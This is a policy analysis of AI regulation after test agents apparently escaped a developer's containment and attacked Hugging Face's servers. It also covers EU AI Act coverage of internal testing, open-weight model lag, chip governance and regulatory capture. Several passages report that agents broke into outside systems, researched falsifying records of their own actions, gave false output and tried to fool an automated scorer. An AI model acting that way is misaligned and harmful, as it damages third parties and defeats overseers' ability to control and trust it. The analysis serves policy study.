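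Legal deadlines for reporting usually start when the developer discovers an incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face a day after the alert that led it to the cause, so neither New York's 72-hour deadline nor California's 15-day deadline would have made it act sooner. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company understood what had happened. The 84 days in the Medicare case are also counted from the access rather than its discovery, so they do not by themselves show that anyone missed a deadline.

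A rule meant to shorten the earlier part of the delay has to require good monitoring or reports of near misses. The events of late June were a near miss in that agents had taken over part of a developer's own systems but had not yet harmed Hugging Face.

### The response in Brussels

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for frontier models on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* took the timing as a sign that regulators struggle to keep pace. But Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

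Sources differ on when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August. The office asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

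On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, spoke there about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), which draws on the Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed in Dublin on 14 October that the office had sent requests, but did not name the recipients.

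A Commission spokesperson named both companies in December, telling Bloomberg that the Commission was still assessing their replies. People familiar with the matter said the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. It had not yet begun the formal proceedings it was planning.

### Whether the AI Act covers a test

The AI Act may not apply to a company's work before release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

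On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called its model "pre-release", which suggests that it would eventually go on sale. A week later the company added that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. If that is right, the exemption might never have ended for this model.

The Commission has offered a way around this. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, and who gave Hugging Face as an example. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were on another company's live servers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental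 agent starts operating in the real world.

A developer's lawyers would have a good argument against the official's reading. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial, run to gather data, of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accidental break-in. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of business, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. Even if a court accepted the official's reading, the Act's main duties, which are to assess and reduce risk in advance, would begin only after the model had escaped.

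The Act may already cover internal use. The Commission told MLex that testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this did not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks legislators need to update the Act if the exemption covers such incidents, because the risk begins when a capability exists rather than when the public gets access to it.

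Pistillo argues that the Act covers internal deployment because a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the Union. This would not apply if the company developed and deployed the system solely for scientific research and development. Research and testing before internal deployment would also fall outside the Act.

This reading fits the July case less well than it fits a model that staff use for everyday work. The agents were taking a test, and testing is close to the core of what the exemption covers. The phrase "putting into service" applies to AI systems, but the frontier duties fall on models, for which the Act uses only "placing on the market". An American company can also keep its internal work on American servers and argue that no use took place in the Union. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports both sides. It exempts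 models that a company uses for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

The Commission could avoid most of these questions by focusing on models already on the market. A developer's duty to manage the risks of such a model covers its whole lifecycle, including the period before release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and OpenAI called only the other model pre-release, which implies that Sol was already available. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to Sol. If Sol was on the EU market, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed the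 risk of testing it with reduced safeguards. Bloomberg's sources hint at such a case when they describe the incidents as a possible failure to assess risk during internal research. This seems the safest legal route, although the case would centre on Sol's small part in the attack.

### What the Code of Practice adds

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code of Practice, which is more explicit than the Act about work before release. Pistillo quotes commitments to assess and reduce risks along the "entire model lifecycle", and to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Signatories also have to tell the Commission how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they plan to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research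 among the sources of systemic risk.

The Code also requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning that the model was involved. The Act itself requires only a report "without undue delay".

The Code applies only where the Act does, because it explains how to fulfil duties under the Act and does not create new ones. If the prototype is outside the Act, the Commission probably cannot fine a company for breaking a promise about it. The Commission's other powers also suit products better than experiments. It can restrict a model's availability in the EU, but this would achieve little against a model that nobody sells. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex that fines are the most the AI Office can impose, which understates its powers.

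### Rules that do reach internal use

California's SB 53 avoids the European dispute because it mentions internal use directly. It requires large frontier developers to address catastrophic risk from their use of their own models, both in their published plans and in their regular summaries to the state. The duties can begin before a model is finished, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run of the required size.

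| Rule | When it applies | Duties for internal use | Would it cover the Hugging Face incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | On release, and possibly earlier | Risk management before release for models that the Act covers | Disputed |
| SB 53 | From the start of a large training run | A published plan and summaries, normally every three months | Yes for the plan and summaries, but it may not count as a reportable incident |
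| FRONTIER Act (bill) | During development | Incident reports within 72 hours, possible stop orders | Probably, as a loss of control |
| China's 2023 measures | When a service is offered to the public in China | None | No |

It is unclear whether California would have received an incident report. Nobody was hurt, so the state would have had to rely on the clause about a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some false output. But Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were mostly trying to fool an automated scoring program, and a developer could argue that this was not deception against the company. The state would also have had to show that the episode demonstrated a materially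 higher risk of catastrophe.

The regular summaries would probably have been too slow to help. The break-in began on 11 July, 60 days after the first agent's note on 12 May, so both events could have fallen between two summaries. The summaries are better suited to slower changes, such as a developer handing more of its research to its models.

### The burden on research

The main objection to such rules is that most AI research is harmless, so a law that covered every experiment would be a large burden for little gain. The European exemption lets a university or a small company try out an idea without first asking a lawyer. A law without that exemption could also discourage companies from looking for risks, as badly designed liability can. OpenAI, for example, had reduced its models' safeguards while testing them for dangerous hacking skills, because testers learn little about what a model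 can do if it refuses to try.

OpenAI said in July that its new containment controls came "at the cost of research velocity", though it gave no figure. No regulator had ordered the controls, which suggests that the company thought its earlier ones were too loose. Laboratories may not all need the same controls, since a small model that can't get out of a test environment needs much weaker ones.

Legislators can reduce the burden by tying duties to the conditions of an experiment rather than its subject. Rules for pathogen laboratories work this way, requiring stricter containment for more dangerous organisms whatever the scientists hope to learn. For AI, the strictest duties could apply only when a developer runs a near-frontier model as an agent, with reduced safeguards and a possible route to outside systems. Most university research would meet none of these conditions. A rule that covers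 the company rather than the model would avoid disputes over whether a prototype counts, but it would still have to distinguish risky tests from ordinary ones.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many experiments such a rule would affect. The forecast of about 15 new models a year near the frontier is based on released models, so it misses prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes that prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers could report the number of experiments without revealing how they built the models, and legislators would have a better idea of the rule's burden.

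Near-miss reports would probably add little work, because a developer has to investigate a serious alert anyway. After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked the activity to a particular test and could have sent a short account to a regulator. An official might have agreed with them that the test could continue, but could also have compared the account with reports from other developers, which OpenAI's staff could not do.

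## How capability spreads beyond the few

Rules that apply only to frontier developers stop covering everyone with a dangerous capability once another group acquires it. That can happen in three main ways. Training gets cheaper as algorithms and chips improve, so a smaller company can eventually build an equally capable model. Some developers publish their weights, so others can run their models. Companies that are behind can also train their own models on a leading model's outputs.

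### Cheaper training

Chips improve fairly slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in operations per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. Algorithms improve faster. Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If it rises *g*-fold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^25 after

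ln 10 / ln *g*

years. Estimates of *g* differ so much that the answer ranges from about seven months to more than three years.

The study usually cited, by Ho and colleagues (2024), found a threefold improvement a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, gives a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models on one scale of capability, estimates sixfold, or ninefold for the models with the best algorithms of their time. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

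| Estimate | Improvement a year | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.1 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 3.3 to 1.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6-fold | 1.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms | 9-fold | 1.0 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 0.8 to 0.6 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different years and stages of training. Ho and colleagues studied the first stage of training in models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and included later training, such as the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. It also measured catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A developer that trains its model on the answers of a leading model, or on problems that resemble the benchmarks, will look more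 efficient than it is.

The data are also limited. The central estimate of sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a range of 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. It adds that much of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. That could slow diffusion, because a company can keep a dataset secret more easily than an idea that former employees remember.

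Comparing two individual models can show an even larger drop in training compute than the averages do. In Epoch AI's database, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same capability score. Epoch AI estimates that Claude took 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and DeepSeek-R1 took 4.0 × 10^24, about an eighth as much. Two models can't establish a yearly rate, since one company may have used its chips better. But by these estimates, a regulator who assumed that DeepSeek would need as much compute as Anthropic would have been wrong by a factor of about eight.

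### Published weights

A company that downloads a model doesn't have to train one, so the follower lag for most users depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind the best models overall. Epoch AI measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date when no model was clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months.

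"Not clearly better" is a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of them. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI says the true lag may be longer still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and because leading companies do not always release their best models.

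*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, tried to measure the first of these effects. It compared when closed and open models first reached a given score on each of 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the scores.

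Government testers have found similar lags. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. On a public benchmark of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87%. GLM-5.2 was further behind on a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, scoring 42% to Opus 4.8's 61%.

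The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models trail the best models by four to seven months on cyberattacks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also simulated attacks on whole networks. In one simulation, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and the simulated networks have no defenders. AISI also made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so their true lag might be slightly shorter.

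| Measurement | Lag in months | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4, or 6 on the stricter test | Relies heavily on public benchmarks |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 4 to 6 | Developers may train for the tests |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 8 to 10 | Outside hosts may run open models badly |
| General ability, GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | 6 | One model |
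| Cyberattacks (AISI) | 4 to 7 | Few network tests, nothing on other dangers |

It is unclear whether the lag is growing. AISI's figure for cyber tasks has shrunk from the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. Epoch AI's general figure rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in 2026. *How far behind are open models* also found that the lag had been growing since January 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

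All of these figures describe gaps that open models have already closed. Nobody can yet say how long followers will take to match the newest models, and AISI warns against assuming that followers will repeat the large jump in hacking ability it saw in Mythos and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Three months after that jump, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish. They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It never took full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 cases on average. But it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and only four publicly released closed models had completed it in earlier tests.

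Followers' models are also cheap to use. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Followers' safeguards are also weak. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks where CAISI asked it to build a working attack. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove the refusals altogether.

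Compute thresholds may miss these models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is 3% below the European threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. The estimate is too rough to tell whether the model is actually below the European threshold.

### Learning from a leader's answers

A follower can also build on a leader's work through distillation. It sends many questions to the leader's model through the ordinary paid interface, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Worked solutions to hard problems are especially useful, because the follower's model can learn the method from them as well as the result. The follower still needs a reasonably good model to start from, but it saves some of the cost of discovering what good answers look like.

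Little public evidence shows how much followers gain by distilling leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model. Kratsios is an official of a rival government, and Kimi K3's test results can't confirm his allegation. A model distilled from a leading one would be expected to come close to it but remain behind, and so would a model from a company with fewer chips.

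Developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, limiting how many questions each customer can ask and closing accounts that seem to be collecting training data, but a determined follower can spread its questions over thousands of accounts. Keeping a model inside the company prevents distillation completely, so the follower lag for distillation starts at release. A developer that releases a model quickly shortens the time it alone has the ability, but also ends the secrecy that makes internal deployment hard to regulate.

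### Two clocks

The follower lag, *F*, is roughly four to ten months for open-weight models, based on the measurements above. Subtracting the regulatory lag, *L*, from *F* gives how long a rule that binds only the leaders covers everyone with a given capability. The slowest case in the table is the AI Act, with 44 months from ChatGPT's release to enforcement.

| Kind of rule | *L* in months | Cover if *F* = 4 | Cover if *F* = 10 |
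|---|---|---|---|
| New law at the AI Act's pace | 44 | None, 40 months late | None, 34 months late |
| Administrative rules at China's pace in 2023 | 8.5 | None, 4.5 months late | 1.5 months |
| Standing duty already in force | About 0 | 4 months | 10 months |

A legislature that waits for a dangerous ability to appear and then writes a rule for the companies that have it will almost certainly be too late. Even China's unusually fast procedure would barely have kept up. Doubling the speed of legislation would not change this, because the AI Act, which took 44 months, would still have taken 22.

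Standing duties avoid this delay and can also cover internal deployment. If a developer uses a model privately for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and followers need four more months to match it, the developer has the ability to itself for ten months. By the time the followers catch up, the leaders will usually have newer models, which the duties will also cover. Regulating leading developers therefore can't contain a particular ability for long, but it can cover each new ability while only the leaders have it.

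### What the interval is good for

A few months are too short to write a statute, but officials, developers and the people who might suffer an attack can still do a good deal:

- Government testers can learn what leading models can do, and so roughly what anyone will be able to do within a year.
- Software companies and hospitals can use the leading model to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.
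- Developers and outside researchers can work out safety procedures, such as ways to detect misuse, while a handful of companies control all the copies.
- Officials can warn potential victims, share what they know with other governments and decide what to ask of the next company that wants to publish weights.

Cybersecurity is the clearest case. AISI describes the lag on cyber tasks as time for defenders to prepare, but that time is useful only if fixes reach users. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and turning it into a working attack used to take a skilled person. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could do this with security fixes for the Firefox browser before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Finding more flaws with a leading model could therefore make some users less safe if companies publish fixes faster than they deliver them.

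Open-weight models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue is probably right about companies with his firm's expertise, but the critic's point applies to most other organisations.

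The Next Web also reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models does not cover open models so far. Officials would therefore miss the last chance to examine an open model before it is published.

### Whether the leaders stay ahead

If followers eventually catch up completely, a regulator who watches only the leaders will oversee a shrinking share of the most capable models. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that something like this will happen. In their model, a "meek" developer spends $1,000 a year on training, while the leader starts with the same budget in 2017 and increases it 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold.

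The mechanism is diminishing returns. Developers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss, which is lower for better models. Gundlach and colleagues assume that loss depends on effective compute *C*, adjusted for better algorithms, according to

loss = 1070 *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7.

Loss can't fall below 1.7, however much compute is used, because human writing is never fully predictable. The leader approaches this floor first and then has little left to gain, while the meek developer keeps improving. With their numbers, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is by then spending some 340,000 times as much.

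That result seems to leave little for a regulator of leading developers to do, but the same equations also give the delay in time. The leader's effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 × 3.6 ≈ 14-fold a year and the meek developer's 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 3.9-fold. To match the model that the leader has after *t* years, the meek developer needs

*t* × ln 14 / ln 3.9 ≈ 1.9*t*

years. It reaches the leader's fifth-year level only after nearly ten years, and the tenth-year level after about nineteen. The gap in quality shrinks while the delay grows. If a dangerous ability appears at a particular level of loss, the leaders would have it to themselves for longer and longer, at least compared with someone on a fixed budget.

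Real followers increase their budgets. A follower that always trains with a tenth of the leader's compute and uses the same algorithms would be ln 10 / ln 14 ≈ 0.87 years behind, or a little over ten months. Most measured lags are shorter, which suggests that followers have more than a tenth of the leader's compute, use it better or learn from the leaders' models.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, argues that greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer do more with its budget, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first. For example, a discovery that halves the cost of training lets a small company match last year's best model, and lets the leader train a model it previously couldn't afford. Pilz, Heim and Brown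 conclude that leading developers should test for dangers and share what they find, while governments prepare for the same capabilities to spread.

In both models, old capabilities spread, but the models differ on how much the leaders' next step is worth. Gundlach and colleagues explain convergence by assuming that AI systems learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. They say they are uncertain about systems that learn from reinforcement learning or self-generated data, methods that most frontier developers now use. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that a small difference in loss can matter a lot in a contest, such as one between an attacker and a defender.

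Long tasks magnify small differences as well. Suppose one model gets each step of an attack right 99% of the time and another 95%. If they cannot correct mistakes, they complete a 32-step attack with probabilities of

0.99^32 ≈ 73% and 0.95^32 ≈ 19%.

Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern in their own calculations, in which the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps.

Their data on real models are mixed. Among commercial models, those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best models at any price. When they compared open models of a fixed size with the best ones, the gap seemed constant or growing, though they call that evidence inconclusive. The first comparison may matter more to users, who want to run a good model cheaply, and the second to developers who want to build one.

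Better algorithms may also help small training runs less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an estimate of 22,000-fold progress over ten years (2.7-fold a year) with perhaps only 20-fold (1.35-fold a year) for runs of 10^16 FLOP. The meek developer's $1,000 budget buys about 10^20 FLOP, so this developer may gain less each year than Gundlach and colleagues assume. A company such as DeepSeek trains at a scale much closer to the frontier and probably gets most of the benefit.

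Better evidence would come from recording, over several years and on private tests, when leaders and followers first reach the same dangerous ability. If the delay shrinks for long attacks as well as for quiz questions, followers are catching up. If followers match leaders on old tests but leaders keep gaining abilities that followers lack, Pilz, Heim and Brown are right. The 2026 results fit their account better so far. In July, Kimi K3 failed the hardest part of the browser test, which the best closed models often passed. By October, GLM-5.3 was producing working attacks on Firefox. The two tests are too different to give a precise lag, but they suggest that leaders are ahead by a fairly short time.

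### Controlling the chips

A government can't recall an idea or a published model, but it might be able to control the chips that other developers need to catch up. Export restrictions already do this at the point of sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor chips, verify what their owners claim or restrict their use, and rates how close each is to working.

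The methods that work now are fairly crude. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. Electricity meters can reveal a large data centre, but their readings don't show whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from patterns of power and network use, though researchers tested it on customers who were not trying to hide anything.

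More precise control would require changes to the chips. In one design, up to 10,000 small security circuits spread across a chip would stop it from working when its licence runs out. Each circuit has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to count every operation. A third would reuse counters that the H100 already has. This is the cheapest option but the easiest to cheat, because Nvidia built the counters for finding faults. Ansari says this kind of metering still needs research.

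Ansari cites an estimate that developing such chips would take 18 months to four years and getting enough of them into use would take another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Chip controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that concentration to last about as long. If a government starts late, the technology could be ready just as new manufacturers make it easy to avoid.

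Algorithms would also keep improving in the meantime. At a threefold efficiency gain each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 2 × 10^23 after five and a half years and 1.5 × 10^22 after eight. Metering meant to stop anyone from reproducing today's models would then have to track thousands of small and mostly harmless training runs. The largest runs would remain easy to find, so metering is better suited to discovering an unknown frontier developer, or checking that countries keep an agreement to slow down, than to containing an old capability. It would do even less to contain published models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

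### Preparing for what will spread

Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), assume that some dangerous capabilities will spread anyway. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Their measures avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For an attack on a hospital's computers, a government could ban ransom payments so that attackers have less to gain. The hospital could patch its software, watch for intruders, and keep backups and paper procedures so that a successful attack doesn't stop surgery.

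Adaptation works no matter who built the model, even if it was a foreign company or someone has removed the safeguards. It also leaves people free to use AI for harmless purposes. But it requires thousands of organisations to act instead of five or ten, and those with the oldest computers often have the least money. A hospital that took several years to adopt AI is unlikely to replace its software in the four to ten months before followers catch up. Governments therefore can't wait until a leading model shows a dangerous capability to start preparing. That warning is more useful for deciding which preparations are most urgent.

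Some dangers are also much harder to defend against than others. A software company can send a fix to every user at almost no cost, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, but did not check whether the answers were right. The materials for biological weapons may be easier to control than the model. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a downloaded model still needs DNA, and the companies that make it to order can check customers and refuse dangerous sequences. There are far fewer of these companies than people who can download a model.

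## How regulators come to depend on the firms they regulate

A government can prepare for a dangerous capability before it spreads only if it hears about the capability in time, usually from the company that built the model. A regulator can manage to watch five or ten companies, but with so few, it has few other sources of evidence and expertise. The same companies hold the evidence about their models, employ many of the people who can interpret it, help write the technical standards and pay for lobbying. They can also stop cooperating with the regulator where the law doesn't require it.

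Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving it. Accusations of capture are common in AI policy but rarely proven. Regular meetings with ministers are not evidence that a developer changed a rule, and a rule that companies like may still be a good one.

### Evidence and expertise

Outside evaluators depend on developers for nearly everything they examine. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which can make their conclusions less reliable. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word, so a developer has some say in how closely evaluators examine its models.

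Bank regulators have faced a similar problem. A bank with riskier assets must hold more capital, and large banks may estimate the risk with their own models. Mehta notes that banks chose assumptions that made their assets look safer. International regulators responded by requiring a bank's risk-weighted assets to be set at no less than 72.5% of what a standard method gives. If the bank's model produces $50 billion of risk-weighted assets and the standard method produces $100 billion, the bank has to hold capital against $72.5 billion.

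Mehta suggests that AI developers likewise disclose their own risk scores beside scores from standard tables, so that any large difference is visible. A regulator could then challenge a company without knowing as much as the company does. But the regulator would first need a standard method for scoring frontier models, and nobody has agreed on one.

Governments can also hire their own experts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many governments lack the technical knowledge to police AI and rely on large companies to regulate themselves, and it presents the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as an alternative. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister in 2023, told the newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

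Sunak has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official advice on the appointment, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, records that he met the company once while in office, at a roundtable, and may have come across it at larger events. It reports no suggestion that he made any decision in expectation of the job.

In a second British case, Anthropic gave a global lobbying role in September 2026 to Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds research. The government reportedly at first allowed him to keep both positions, and Anthropic said he would stay out of any ARIA business that involved the company. He soon resigned from ARIA. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, asked ministers what assessment they had made before approving the arrangement. Chi Onwurah,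 who chairs the science committee, asked what would have stopped commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs.

Neither case includes evidence of a changed rule. Firms may also influence officials without offering them anything. James Kwak, a legal scholar who studied the regulation of banks before 2008, calls it "cultural capture" when officials come to share an industry's assumptions because they move in the same circles. This could easily happen in AI, since few people outside the companies have worked on frontier models.

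Mehta proposes a waiting period before officials can join a laboratory, disclosure of private meetings, rule-making panels that include other interests, and technical staff inside the regulator. The waiting period conflicts with hiring technical staff, because a specialist who could earn far more at a developer may turn down a government job that closes off that option for two years.

### Lobbying and elections

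American companies have to report their federal lobbying every quarter. OpenAI's filings add up to $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta's come to about $24 million for 2024. These totals cover all of the companies' federal lobbying, including on copyright and energy, and don't measure what it achieved.

Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, announced more than $100 million in funding in August 2025. Its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future has to name its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but Public First Action, as a nonprofit, generally does not.

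People and companies at the frontier gave money to opposing sides, so the developers are not a single interest. The spending is also hard to connect to a result. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, as its first target in a congressional race. Governor Hochul signed the act a month later, subject to amendments that replaced several of its tests with California's. The group may have encouraged her to weaken the bill, but she could also have wanted to spare companies two different sets of rules.

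### The model British testers did not get

Companies can have influence without spending anything when their cooperation is voluntary. In October 2025 a member of the British Parliament asked about making pre-release tests compulsory. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in a written answer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) that AISI evaluated models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had tested more than 30.

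The arrangement worked well in April 2026, when AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times described this as the first time a company had withheld a major model from AISI before launch.

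Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to expand access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, addressed the matter in a letter that month. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the institute as writing that Anthropic "made clear" at the time that nobody outside the United States had the model. Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic stated the restriction but not the reason for it.

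A likely reason emerged on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But the Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). American testers may have already finished with Astra, or officials may have applied the policy less consistently than the quotation suggests.

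On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked how long this would last, he said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

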